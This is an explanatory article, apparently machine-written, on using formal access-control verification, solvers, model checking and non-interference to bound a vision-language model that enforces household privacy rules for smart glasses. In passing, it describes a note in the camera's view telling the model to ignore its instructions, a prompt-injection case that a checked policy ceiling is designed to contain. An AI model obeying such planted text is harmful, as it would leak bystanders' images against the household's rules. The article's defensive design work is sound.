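# Can formal access-control verification bound a language model that enforces visual privacy rules?

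## How a visual privacy policy engine works and what it means to bound it

A visual privacy policy engine is software that decides which parts of a camera's view may leave a device and who may receive them. It belongs to access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what with which data. In a hospital's record system or a company's file store, administrators write their rules as a policy, and the policy engine permits or denies each request from a person or program. Smart glasses and home cameras pose the same problem, but it is harder because the data are pictures and nobody has labelled what is in them.

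Language models offer a way around the missing labels. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, can process a scene together with a rule in ordinary English and return a verdict. Some research prototypes for the home work this way. But such a model lacks the best feature of a written policy, which is that software can check it by proof for every possible request. How far such proofs can limit what a language model lets through depends on where the model sits in the system and on what "limit" means.

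### One frame, from pixels to release

Suppose one member of a household wears smart glasses whose assistant runs on a company's servers. The household has three rules: no documents from the study, no guests without their consent, and nothing a guest would find embarrassing. The consent rule addresses a familiar complaint. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026) quotes one woman as saying, "I had no say".

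The wearer stands at the desk in the study and asks the assistant where the car keys are. The camera takes a frame that shows the keys, a letter from the bank, and a guest in the doorway who has just spilled wine down his shirt.

A learned component, the perception step, now turns pixels into attributes, which are named facts that a policy can test, such as that a region is a document, the room is the study or a guest is present. *VisGuardian* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for augmented-reality glasses in homes. A small object detector looks for private things such as signed documents, phones and medicine, and a lookup table gives each kind a sensitivity level, a category and a place. The system covers everything it detects before an app receives the frame, and the wearer can then uncover items singly or in groups. The detector version, selected mainly for its speed and small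 size, had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.54 on public test images, so about a third of its detections were wrong and it missed nearly half of the private objects. The places are also rough, because the table files signed documents under "office" whether they lie in the study or on the kitchen table.

Consent is harder to determine because the image doesn't show it. Somebody has to signal it, and *BLINDSPOT* (2025) is one attempt to let bystanders do so. SITARA, a system described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), blurs every face by default, encrypts the original regions and restores them through a trusted service once the person agrees. The same survey covers design work on consent that people can later withdraw. The attribute "this guest consents" therefore comes from a record outside the camera, and the system must match that record to the right face at the right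 time.

There is no obvious detector for "embarrassing". VisGuardian has a similar difficulty with "drunk", which is a state rather than an object, and uses visible beer or other alcohol as a proxy. A stained shirt would need its own proxy.

With the attributes in place, the engine can decide. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a policy language from Amazon Web Services in which a request names who is asking, what they want to do, which data they want to do it to, and the circumstances. Two of the household's rules might look like this in Cedar:

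```
permit (principal == App::"assistant",
        action == Action::"send", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.kind == "document" && resource.room == "study" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.showsGuest && !resource.guestConsents };
```

A forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so the assistant gets the region with the keys but not the letter or the guest. If a shopping app asks for the same frame, Cedar denies the request because no permit rule matches, a behavior called default deny. The embarrassment rule is missing because someone would first have to define an attribute for it, and something would then have to fill it in.

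The last component edits the image to match the decision. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) covers each detected person with a plain grey rectangle before the frame leaves the glasses, and keeps an encrypted copy for later restoration. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that follow a shared screen, redacts with fixed patterns and without a model, and is intended only to reduce exposure.

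*Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (Zaree, Katevas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends each pixel either unchanged or black, depending on whether the user's question needs it. The method would black out the letter if the user asked about keys, but would send it if the user asked about the letter, because it treats whatever the question needs as eligible for disclosure. Authorisation is outside the paper's scope. The household's rules are about permission, which is a separate test from need.

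### All requests, or a sample of them

The permit set of a policy is the set of all requests that the policy allows. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, write it as

sem(P) = { r ∈ R : P permits r },

where R is the request universe, meaning every request that the declared vocabulary can express. In a toy version of the household with five kinds of object, six rooms, three guest states (absent, consenting, not consenting), four apps and two actions, R has 5 × 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 720 members. A computer could try them all. Real policies also test strings and sets, which makes listing hopeless, so the tools translate the policy into a formula and pass it to an SMT solver. This is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and sets can be true, and gives an example if it can. Had the household forgotten its consent rule, the solver would return a concrete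 request as a counterexample: the assistant, sending a region that shows a guest, with consent false. For the example policies that Cutler and colleagues analysed, encoding and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

Testing covers a finite sample, so a system that passes a thousand tests could still fail on the next request. A proof covers every request in R, but nothing outside it. The toy universe has 720 members, and none of them is a picture. It contains the combination "document, study, assistant, send", but whether the bank letter on the desk produces that combination depends on the perception step, which the proof doesn't cover.

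### Four places for the model

A language model can write the policy beforehand and play no part in the decisions, as in AutoCedar. The model proposes a Cedar policy, and a solver compares it with limits that the system has calculated from small pieces, each approved separately by a person or another model. The upper limit, or ceiling, is itself a policy, and the final policy must not permit anything the ceiling doesn't. The proof applies to the finished policy text, regardless of how the model arrived at it or whether it would write the same text tomorrow. The approved pieces can still have the wrong meaning. In an example by Vatsa and colleagues, a rule about band members turns into a test for the role "band member", which would let the members of any band download the album, and they note that no later check can catch the mistake. A household could make the same mistake with "guest" if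 its vocabulary recorded that some visitor had consented but not which one.

Alternatively, the model can supply attributes to a fixed engine. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents that handle email and files. The model picks from predefined values, such as whether a piece of text came from an untrusted source, and a policy that a solver has checked in advance determines the decision. Other values come directly from the system's state, without a model. In the home, the system could supply the identity of the requesting app this way, but it would need the model to determine that an object is a document.

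*From See to Shield* (Akcay, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a detector sorts regions of an image into sensitivity groups, and a fixed policy for each group determines who holds the key to decrypt it. A proof about the policy over attribute values can show that nobody without the right attribute can open the most sensitive group, but it can't show that the detector sorted the regions correctly. If the detector puts the bank letter in the least sensitive group, far too many people can read it even though the policy works exactly as proved.

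The model can also decide each case itself, as in SituGuard, a prototype for homes that Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models*. This approach is appealing for the household's third rule because a model can at least try to judge what is "embarrassing" without anyone defining the word. But it leaves no policy text to verify, only a preference in ordinary language and a network with billions of numerical weights. A proof would have to be about the model as a function from images and instructions to verdicts.

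Finally, the model can decide under a checked ceiling, where the system releases data only if both the model and the ceiling permit the request. If M is the set of requests the model would allow and C is the set the ceiling permits, the system allows only the requests in M ∩ C, which lies inside C whatever M is. The household could put the study rule and the consent rule in the ceiling and leave embarrassment to the model, which can then refuse more than the ceiling does but never allow more. The proof covers the ceiling and the gate that combines the two answers.

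### Three meanings of "bound"

Bounding the engine could mean limiting the model's own decisions, so that the VLM never answers "permit" for an image of a study document. Proving such a limit is feasible in small artificial worlds. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that queries a language model for its action in every reachable state and builds a formal model of the resulting behaviour. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a formal model, then tests whether a property holds. The result is exact for that language model with its random seed fixed, but the method needs a world with a finite and manageable number of states. A one-megapixel colour image can take 256 to the power of three million values. That is too many to query the model on, and even if it were possible, someone would still have to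 define, in pixels, which images show a study document.

The ceiling sets a different limit, on what can leave the system whatever the model decides. This limit holds even if the model is careless or a note stuck to the fridge tells it to ignore its instructions, provided that the note cannot also corrupt the attributes. It also requires a gate that cannot be bypassed. ActGov explicitly assumes that no action has outside effects without first passing the check. The limit does not cover what the perception system misses. For example, Umair and colleagues guarantee that a person's raw appearance stays on the glasses only for the regions that the detector selects, and they measure the misses separately.

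Withholding a region of an image can still leave the information in it exposed. Zaree and colleagues had a model guess where street and outdoor photographs were taken. It placed 25.7% of the untouched images within a kilometre of the true location, and still placed 5.8% that closely after their masking. Withholding the information is the stronger requirement, and its formal version is non-interference, the property that changing a secret never changes what an outsider sees.

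The remaining sense of "bound" is statistical. It means a limit on the rate of false permits, which are releases forbidden by the rule as its author meant it. If n independent test cases produce no false permit, the 95% upper limit p on the true rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 1% for 300 cases. A camera that delivers four frames a second produces 14,400 an hour, so if the rules forbid all of them, a 1% rate still means 144 releases an hour. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the scenes the device will record. Most published figures don't provide even this kind of limit. The 5.8% above is a measurement on one benchmark against one attacker, and Zaree and colleagues state that they claim no formal guarantee.

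Limits on output and limits on error rates can work together. Under a ceiling on output, a study document gets out only if perception mislabels it, the written rule misses what the household meant, or the data bypass the gate. Since the model's judgement can no longer cause a leak, the rate to estimate is the perception step's error rate, which is a narrower thing to test than judgement about privacy.

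### Why refusals need their own measure

An engine that denies everything has no false permits and satisfies every ceiling, but it would never help the wearer find the keys. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on filters for model output, similarly points out that a guard proven sound, meaning that it never lets a forbidden output through, may block every output.

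A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, wrongly allowing access and wrongly denying it. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions on phone permissions from 307 people, along with short statements of each person's privacy preferences, and had models decide the same cases. Giving GPT-4o the statements raised its agreement with individual users from 66.5% to 70.4%. Cases in which the model allowed what the user had denied fell from 16.4% to 10.4% of the total, while cases in which it denied what the user had allowed rose from 17.2% to 19.2%. For privacy, the drop in wrongly allowed access matters far more than the four-point gain in agreement.

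Some of those extra refusals may not have been errors. When Groschupp and colleagues showed people a sample of the disagreements, about 60% of those who had chosen "allow" changed their minds and agreed with the model's refusal, while only 27% of those who had chosen "deny" agreed with the model's decision to allow.

A written policy can have a floor as well as a ceiling. The final policy must allow every request that the floor allows. *RAISE* (2026) treats the floor F and ceiling C as lower and upper bounds on the set of requests that the final policy P permits, so that F ⊆ sem(P) ⊆ C, and a solver can check both bounds. These checks may not be enough when permissions run out with use. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) treats safety and the preservation of legitimate work as separate properties, because widening a permission can break a task by letting an early call use up a grant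 that a later call needs. For example, if a guest agrees to one photograph, a looser rule might let the assistant use that consent on a blurred frame.

A ceiling C limits what the model can release but does not guarantee any release, because the model may refuse every request and leave M ∩ C empty. If the household wants certain releases always to go through, such as a picture sent to a relative when someone has fallen, it has to write them as a floor F inside the ceiling and have the gate release (M ∩ C) ∪ F. The gate then allows the requests in F whatever the model decides.

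## Proofs about written access-control policies

An upper limit on what a policy permits is useful only if a computer can prove that the policy stays within it. This usually takes milliseconds for a fixed policy over a fixed vocabulary. But no general method exists once people can pass permissions on to one another, as has been known since 1976.

### Permissions that change hands

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer's permissions as an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning a person or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. For a household with two camera feeds it might look like this:

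| | Living-room feed | Study feed |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer | own, view | own, view |
| Cousin | view | |
| Cousin's friend | | |

Commands change the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it runs through a fixed list of steps, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. There are no loops or branches. A command for sharing a feed could be:

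```
command INVITE(host, visitor, feed)
  if own in (host, feed)
  then enter view into (visitor, feed)
end
```

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can enter a given right into a cell that lacked it. A "yes" doesn't necessarily mean there is a problem, since INVITE is meant to give people the right to view. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. Once the wearer is deleted, nobody left owns a feed, so INVITE can't spread the right any further. If the command tested for `view` instead of `own`, the cousin could invite the friend, and the friend could invite anyone.

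With one command, the answer is easy to find. But Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find it for every set of commands. Their proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols along an endless tape. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

In the construction, each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself. The subject under the machine's reading head has one more right over itself, representing the machine's current state. Every rule of the machine becomes a command. For example, the rule "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and go to state p" becomes a command that checks that a subject has the rights q and X over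 itself, replaces them with Y, and gives the subject to its left the right p over itself. When the head moves past the end of the tape used so far, a command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at a time, so the matrix simulates the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

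The theorem still allows a proof that one particular system is safe. Restricting the commands can also make the question decidable in general, though deciding it may take a lot of computation. If each command may perform only a single step, the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic", since a command can't create a file and also name its owner. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, but that version is complete for polynomial space and so is probably harder still. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides, the question stays undecidable if only deletion is forbidden, so that rights can only accumulate. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more specialised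 system whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter.

The 1976 paper also contained mistakes, which Tripunitara and Li corrected in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. One was the assumption that deletions never matter when commands perform a single step. They do matter under the original definition, because taking the right to view away from the cousin and then giving it back counts as a leak, although the cousin ends up with nothing new. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the NP-completeness result stands. They also argue for a more natural definition, which compares each later matrix with the starting one, and show that safety remains undecidable under it.

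A fixed ceiling avoids part of this problem, because a gate that compares every request with the same reviewed text doesn't need to predict how permissions will spread. But if the ceiling permits "household members" to view a feed, and any member can add another, the safety question becomes who can become a member, and the ceiling restricts access only as much as the procedure for joining the household does.

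### Exploring every state of a changing policy

A home system with a fixed list of people has a finite number of states, so a model checker can in principle visit all of them. Hu, Kuhn and Xie (2008) proposed a standard structure for such checks, in which an access-control model and the generic properties it should satisfy are both written in the model checker's language. The structure can also generate test cases automatically.

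A small example shows what the checker does. A household's state consists of three facts: who is visiting (nobody, Ana or Ben), whose consent is on file (nobody's, Ana's or Ben's), and whether the glasses are sharing video. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. Visitors come one at a time, and the current visitor can consent, which replaces any earlier consent on file. The wearer can switch sharing off at any time, and can switch it on if nobody is visiting or if anyone's consent is on file. The household starts with no visitor, no consent and sharing off.

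The property to check is a temporal one, which means that it concerns how the system develops over time: in every reachable state, if sharing is on, then either nobody is visiting or the current visitor has consented. The checker finds a violation after two transitions:

1. The wearer switches sharing on in an empty house.
2. Ana arrives.

This sequence is a counterexample trace. It shows that the policy tests consent only when sharing starts. Suppose the household repairs this by making every arrival switch sharing off. The checker then returns a longer trace:

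1. Ana arrives.
2. Ana consents.
3. Ana leaves.
4. Ben arrives.
5. The wearer switches sharing on, because a consent is on file.

The second repair tests whether the consent on file belongs to the person in the house. After that, the checker visits every reachable state and finds no violation. Either fault would have been hard to find by testing requests one at a time, because each command works as written and only the order of events causes the leak.

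Properties can also describe what should remain possible. *Evaluating Access Control Policies through Model Checking*, by Zhang, Ryan and Guelev, presents a tool that checks whether legitimate users have enough permissions to reach their goals, as well as whether intruders can reach theirs. For the household, a legitimate user's goal would be that the wearer can always return to a state in which sharing is on.

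The method's weakness is that each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so thirty facts can produce more than a billion. Model checkers can handle many states at once, but given the result for systems without creation, no technique is likely to make every case easy.

### Comparing a policy with its ceiling

If the policy doesn't change between requests, there is no sequence of events to explore, and a solver can compare two texts directly. Suppose the household's current policy P lets its members view any room except the bedroom:

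```
permit (principal in Group::"household",
        action == Action::"view", resource)
unless { resource.room == "bedroom" };
```

The ceiling C, which the household has reviewed, also requires that no guest is present:

```
permit (principal in Group::"household",
        action == Action::"view", resource)
unless { resource.room == "bedroom" || context.guestPresent };
```

P stays under C if no request exists that P permits and C denies. As formulas about a viewing request r, the two policies are

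P(r) = member ∧ room ≠ bedroom

C(r) = member ∧ room ≠ bedroom ∧ ¬guest

and the solver receives the query P(r) ∧ ¬C(r). This simplifies to

member ∧ room ≠ bedroom ∧ guest,

which has a solution: a household member asks to view the living room while a guest is present. With six rooms and two yes-or-no attributes there are 24 possible viewing requests, of which P permits ten and C permits five. The other five that P permits are all counterexamples, one for each room outside the bedroom, and the solver needs to return only one of them.

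The repair is to add the guest condition to P. Call the result P′. The second query, P′(r) ∧ ¬C(r), becomes

(member ∧ room ≠ bedroom ∧ ¬guest) ∧ (¬member ∨ room = bedroom ∨ guest).

Each of the three alternatives on the right contradicts a condition on the left, so the query is unsatisfiable. Within the vocabulary, P′ therefore permits only requests that C also permits. The reverse query, C(r) ∧ ¬P′(r), has no solution either, so the two policies are equivalent. The reverse query would have exposed a "repair" that denied every request.

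Hughes and Bultan did early work of this kind on XACML, an older standard language for policies, in *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies*. They translated each policy into a form that divides all requests into four classes: permit, deny, error and not applicable. The last two become important below.

An unsatisfiable query proves something about the policy only if the translation into logic is sound, meaning that when the solver finds no solution, no possible request matches the query. Ideally the translation is also complete, so that every solution corresponds to a possible request and the household gets no false alarms. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its translation is sound and complete and the solver can in principle always reach an answer.

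The difficult part was group membership. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a condition that holds only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar doesn't allow circular membership, so the condition can never be true, but a solver without this rule will construct a circle and report a false counterexample. Adding a law that no group ever contains itself would make the problem undecidable, because the law covers all groups at once, and the solver might time out. Cutler and colleagues therefore state the law only for the groups and people that the policy text can refer to. Since the policy's result can't depend on any others, this is enough to rule out the false counterexamples.

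These proofs require a restricted policy language. Cedar has no general loops, for example, and can multiply whole numbers only by a constant. These restrictions hardly matter for rules about rooms, guests and apps.

### What Cedar's proofs cover

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how Cedar's developers modelled the engine as a program in Lean, a language whose proof assistant checks every step of a mathematical argument, and then proved seven properties of it. Three of them confirm the familiar behaviour, that forbid overrides permit and that nothing passes without a matching permit rule, and they follow almost directly from the program. The other four are:

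- The order of the rules, or repeating one, makes no difference.
- When the engine selects only the relevant rules to save time, the decision is the same as with all of them.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error.
- Every function finishes.

The validator's soundness proof takes up 4,686 of the project's 5,714 lines of proof. Soundness matters for privacy because when a Cedar rule causes an error, such as a type error, the engine ignores that rule and decides from the others. This is harmless for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule can leak information.

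The household's consent rule forbids sending a region when `resource.showsGuest && !resource.guestConsents`. If a guest has just arrived and the consent service hasn't created a record, the attribute `guestConsents` is missing. The rule then fails with an error instead of matching, and the engine skips it. The broad rule that lets the assistant send images still applies, so the assistant sends the guest's picture before anyone has asked the guest.

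The validator can prevent this. It reads a schema, which is a list of the attributes that each kind of data must or may have. If the schema lists `guestConsents` as optional, the validator rejects any rule that reads it without first checking that it exists. A version that passes is:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.showsGuest &&
       !(resource has guestConsents && resource.guestConsents) };
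```

A missing record now counts as a refusal. But the theorem applies only while the data match the schema. If the schema requires a consent record for every region and the service sometimes omits one, the leak returns even though the proof is still correct.

Writing the proofs also exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. As of 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that the translation to solver formulas was sound and complete, and were still working on the Lean version. Cedar is part of a longer history of machine-checked work on access control. The survey *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) covers an algorithm for finding conflicting firewall rules, which Capretta and colleagues verified and applied to policies with several hundred thousand rules.

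### From the model to the running engine

Applications use a separate engine written in Rust, which has 15,693 lines of production code, compared with 1,673 in the Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues considered deploying code generated from Lean, but judged that it would be hard to debug and maintain. Instead, they check the Rust engine against the Lean model by differential random testing. A generator produces millions of random policies, data sets and requests, sends each to both programs, and reports any case where the answers differ. These tests run daily, for six hours on each target.

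Together with direct tests of the Rust code, this process found 21 bugs. Some were disagreements about details, such as how to measure the length of a string or whether an IP address may contain octal numbers. The bugs that the tests missed, which the developers found in other ways and fixed, are more worrying. One was an incorrect implementation of `in`, the operation that checks whether somebody belongs to a group. The household's policy uses it to check who is a member. The generator never produced an input that triggered the fault. Random inputs can also be less varied than their number suggests. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the rule conditions were just "true" or "false".

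Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, close much of this gap by generating the engine from its specification. They were responding to commercial and open-source security gateways that implemented correct policies with faulty code. The OPNsense firewall, for example, tested whether a permitted address appeared anywhere in the requested web address, so an attacker could reach the user-management page by adding a permitted address to the end of the request.

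Their engine treats a decision as a question about the format of a short message. For each request, it writes the user's role, the number of recent requests, the user's capabilities, eight rule slots and the request itself into fixed positions in a block of 75 bytes. A parser then accepts the block if and only if

count < limit ∧ (rule 1 matches ∨ … ∨ rule 8 matches).

A rule matches a request when it names exactly the requested resource and covers the requested method, and the user has a high enough role and every capability the rule requires. EverParse, a tool that produces parsers together with proofs, turns a 245-line specification into C code, and an SMT solver checks that the code accepts exactly the blocks that satisfy the formula. Since the rules are part of the block, the proof covers every policy that fits in the slots, and an administrator can edit a rule without redoing the proof.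 Unused slots contain a reserved value that no request can match, so an empty policy denies every request.

Parts of the chain must still be trusted without proof. The code that copies values into the block is short but unverified, and copying a value to the wrong position would corrupt the proven parser's input. The proof also assumes that the C compiler and verification tools are correct. A separate unverified component assigns the roles. Iammongkol and colleagues write that their approach and Cedar's both relocate trust rather than eliminate it.

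The cost in expressiveness is considerable. The language has three role levels, no wildcards and no forbid rules, and it matches each resource exactly. The household's rule against sending documents from the study takes one line in Cedar. Here the household would have to list everything the assistant may send. With five kinds of object and six rooms there are 30 combinations, and the rule removes one, which leaves 29 and requires 29 slots. (Consent could become a capability that the system grants only when no unwilling guest is in view.)

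The deployed engine has eight slots. Verifying 24 slots together took about four minutes and 21.7 gigabytes of memory, and verifying 32 ran out of memory. Iammongkol and colleagues handled more slots by verifying blocks of eight separately. With 64 blocks, they could cover all 420 addresses in the OPNsense policy, and verification took under 17 minutes. The code that combines the blocks' answers is unverified, although they argue that it can fail only by denying too much. Four blocks would be enough for the household, but every new kind of object would need another entry for each room.

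### Permissions for a map of the home

The closest application of these methods to smart glasses controls access to maps. Augmented-reality glasses find their position by matching camera images against a three-dimensional map made of points, and a map of a home can reveal its layout and contents. *Verifiable Access Control for Augmented Reality Localization and Mapping* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents VACMaps, which controls who may read such a map, change it, or use it to find their position.

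A VACMaps rule names a person, an action, a space and optional conditions on the time of day and the person's location. Its meaning is a logical formula. Each room is a box, so "this point is in the bathroom" becomes six inequalities on the point's coordinates, of the form l ≤ x ≤ r. In one example, Alice may read the whole map, Bob may read the recreation area and one small bedroom if he is upstairs and it is after nine in the morning, and nobody may read the bathrooms. For a point upstairs, the combined policy is

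(Alice's rule ∨ Bob's rule) ∧ ¬(the point is in a bathroom).

Answering a single request takes no search, because the system fills in the values and the formula reduces to true or false. The solver is useful for auditing. To list everyone who can read the recreation area, VACMaps uses it to find a permitted request, records the person, excludes them and repeats until no solution remains. In the example, this would list only Alice and Bob. VACMaps can also detect that a new rule giving Bob access to a bathroom would have no effect, because the ban overrides it.

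Zhu and colleagues tested the system on a synthetic two-storey family house with a simulated walk through every room. They wrote the policies by hand and compared the system's decisions with the ones they expected in eight situations. In one, someone passes a neighbour's open window, and the system should refuse to map the room behind it. In another, a friend of a friend asks for access that the owner gave only to the friend. These tests check basic function and don't measure how often the system would make mistakes in real homes.

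The timings mostly show how the system scales. On a 2019 laptop, the time to process each video frame rose in proportion to the number of map points in the frame, and remembering recent decisions roughly halved it. Adding spaces made little difference, even beyond 100,000, because the system looks up only the spaces that contain each point. Processing time also rose in proportion to the length of the policy and the number of people it named. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as near real-time, and evaluating the policy is unlikely to be the bottleneck for a home with a dozen rooms and a handful of rules.

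The assumptions are more restrictive. VACMaps takes the policy as given, and its audits can flag suspicious rules but can't establish what the owner wanted. It also assumes that the service provider is honest and that users can't fake their identity. It further assumes that an attacker may forge GPS data but not what the camera sees, because imitating a room accurately enough to fool the system would be too costly. This last assumption is weakest against people who have already been inside, since a former guest may have a video of the living room. Zhu and colleagues also cite research that reconstructs surprisingly good images from stolen map points.

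Even with honest input, positions contain errors. If the system places a point on the bathroom wall a few centimetres too far out, the formula treats the point as part of the hall and applies the hall's rules. Zhu and colleagues leave policies that tolerate such errors to future work.

### Attribute values and the scenes behind them

All of these proofs cover attribute values, not scenes, as the bank letter on the study desk illustrated. Let a(x) be the attribute values that the perception step assigns to a scene x. The containment proof establishes that P′(r) implies C(r) for every combination of values r, including a(x) for any scene x. The household wants no picture to leave while a guest is in the scene. To conclude that from the proof, it must also know that a(x) contains "no guest" only when x contains no guest. If the detector misses a guest asleep under a blanket on the sofa, P′ and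 C both permit the request and the picture goes out.

For some attributes, the perception step can err in a safe direction. A detector that reports guests who aren't there causes needless refusals but no leaks, because both P′ and C only become stricter when a guest is present. The household could tune it to report a guest whenever there is doubt. Rooms are harder, because when the system can't tell the study from the bedroom, "bedroom" is the cautious answer for the viewing rule but "study" is for the rule about documents. The attribute can hold only one value, so the household would have to add an "uncertain" value and write rules that apply both rooms' restrictions to it.

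## Proofs about information flow

A ceiling limits which requests succeed, but not what the recipient can work out from the data or from a refusal. The household's engine could withhold the picture of the guest with the wine stain, and the company behind the assistant could still infer that somebody was in the doorway. Non-interference rules out all such inferences. A camera system whose rules depend on what is in the picture can't fully meet this requirement, so any usable guarantee needs precisely stated exceptions.

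### Two frames, one output

Goguen and Meseguer introduced non-interference in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates their definition for a machine that responds to a sequence of actions. Each action belongs to a domain, such as a user, a program or a device, and the policy lists which domains may influence which others. Let α be the actions so far and a the next one, which the domain dom(a) performs. Let purge(α, dom(a)) be the same sequence without the actions of any domain that must not influence dom(a). The machine is secure if, for every α and a,

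output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a),

where s₀ is the starting state and run gives the state after a sequence of actions. In other words, each domain sees exactly what it would have seen if the forbidden actions had never happened.

For a camera, the secret is part of the input instead of an action. Write x ≈ x′ if two frames differ only in a guest's face, and R(x) for whatever leaves the glasses. Non-interference for the face is then the requirement that

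x ≈ x′ implies R(x) = R(x′).

The plain grey rectangles in the MIRAGE system can pass this test, because their colour doesn't depend on what they cover. The rectangle must also have the same size and position in both frames. If the detector finds a face seen from the front but misses one in profile, the outputs differ and the system fails the test. Blurring, the default in SITARA, fails even with a perfect detector, because each blurred pixel is a mixture of the pixels around it, so a different face gives a different blur.

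It is harder to hide that a guest is there at all. The comparison is then between a frame with the guest and a frame with an empty doorway, and a grey rectangle in only one of them reveals that someone is there.

### When access control is enough

Access-control definitions of security describe a mechanism, while non-interference describes the goal. Rushby notes that it is easy to build a system that satisfies the letter of an access-control definition and is still obviously insecure. The unwinding theorem, also due to Goguen and Meseguer, connects the mechanism to the goal by replacing a claim about whole sequences of actions with conditions on single steps. If two states look the same to an observer, they must still look the same after any single step, and induction extends this to sequences of any length.

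Rushby uses the theorem to show when an access-control mechanism is secure. Suppose the mechanism lists which storage locations each domain may read and write. It then enforces non-interference if four conditions hold:

- What a domain sees depends only on locations it may read.
- When an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations that the acting domain may read.
- An action changes only locations that the acting domain may write.
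- If one domain can write to a location that another can read, the policy lets the writer influence the reader, and the reader may read everything that the writer may read.

On the glasses, the perception step and the component that edits the image together form a redactor, which reads the raw frame and writes an edited one to an outbox. The assistant reads only the outbox. This satisfies the condition on what a domain sees, as long as nothing else about the message varies with the secret. Delay and file size can both vary with it, since a frame with four faces may take longer to redact and a compressed picture of a crowded room is usually larger. The condition on new values holds because the redactor is allowed to read the raw frame. The condition on writing also holds if the assistant can't change the redactor's settings.

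The remaining condition fails because the redactor writes where the assistant reads, so the assistant would need permission to read the raw frame. Every redactor fails this condition, because its purpose is to read what the recipient may not.

Rushby's report is mainly about policies that allow such a go-between. Here, the policy would let information flow from the camera to the redactor and from the redactor to the assistant, but not directly from the camera to the assistant. One of his examples is a trusted "Downgrader" through which information can pass from Top Secret to Confidential. A proof that a system follows such a policy can establish that nothing reaches the assistant except through the redactor, which a ceiling requires. Barthe lists a machine-checked proof of this property for seL4, an operating-system kernel. Rushby calls the question of what the go-between should let through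 "a separate problem".

### Why one run is not enough

A log of one evening can't establish non-interference. Suppose the log shows that the glasses sent a picture of an empty hall. Whether this revealed a secret depends on what they would have sent if a guest had been standing there, and that run isn't in the log.

Unlike secure information flow, the consent rule from the model-checking example can be judged one run at a time. It is a trace property, meaning a set of acceptable runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) show in *Hyperproperties* that secure information flow can't be expressed as a trace property, because it is a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Finkbeiner (2025) adds in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that requirements about knowledge and robustness also involve several runs at once.

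Model checkers therefore need a richer language. The standard temporal logics can refer to only one run at a time, so Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, present logics that can mention several. In such a logic, non-interference has roughly this form:

∀π ∀π′: if π and π′ have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs.

A checker can test this by exploring two copies of the system side by side. The small household has 18 states, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 pairs of states.

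Enforcing non-interference is harder for a runtime monitor, because it observes only what actually happens. Schneider's earlier work on enforceable policies showed that a monitor that observes one run, and can only stop it, enforces nothing beyond safety properties. These are trace properties whose violation is visible at a definite point in the run. Such a monitor can't enforce non-interference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule that implies it.

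Suppose a program sets a public flag to "empty" and changes it to "occupied" only if it detects a guest in the hall. When nobody is there, the flag never changes and every step of the run looks harmless, yet the flag reveals that the hall is empty. A stricter monitor stops any run in which a decision based on a secret is about to change public data. The flag can then never become "occupied", so its value no longer reveals anything. The monitor also stops some harmless programs, and observers can see when it has stopped a program.

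### A refusal is also an answer

The same difficulty affects any engine whose decisions depend on protected content. Suppose the assistant asks for the whole frame, and the engine denies the request if the frame shows a guest who hasn't consented. Let frame x show an empty doorway and frame x′ show such a guest in it. Then R(x) is a picture and R(x′) is a refusal, so non-interference fails even though no pixel of the guest has left the glasses.

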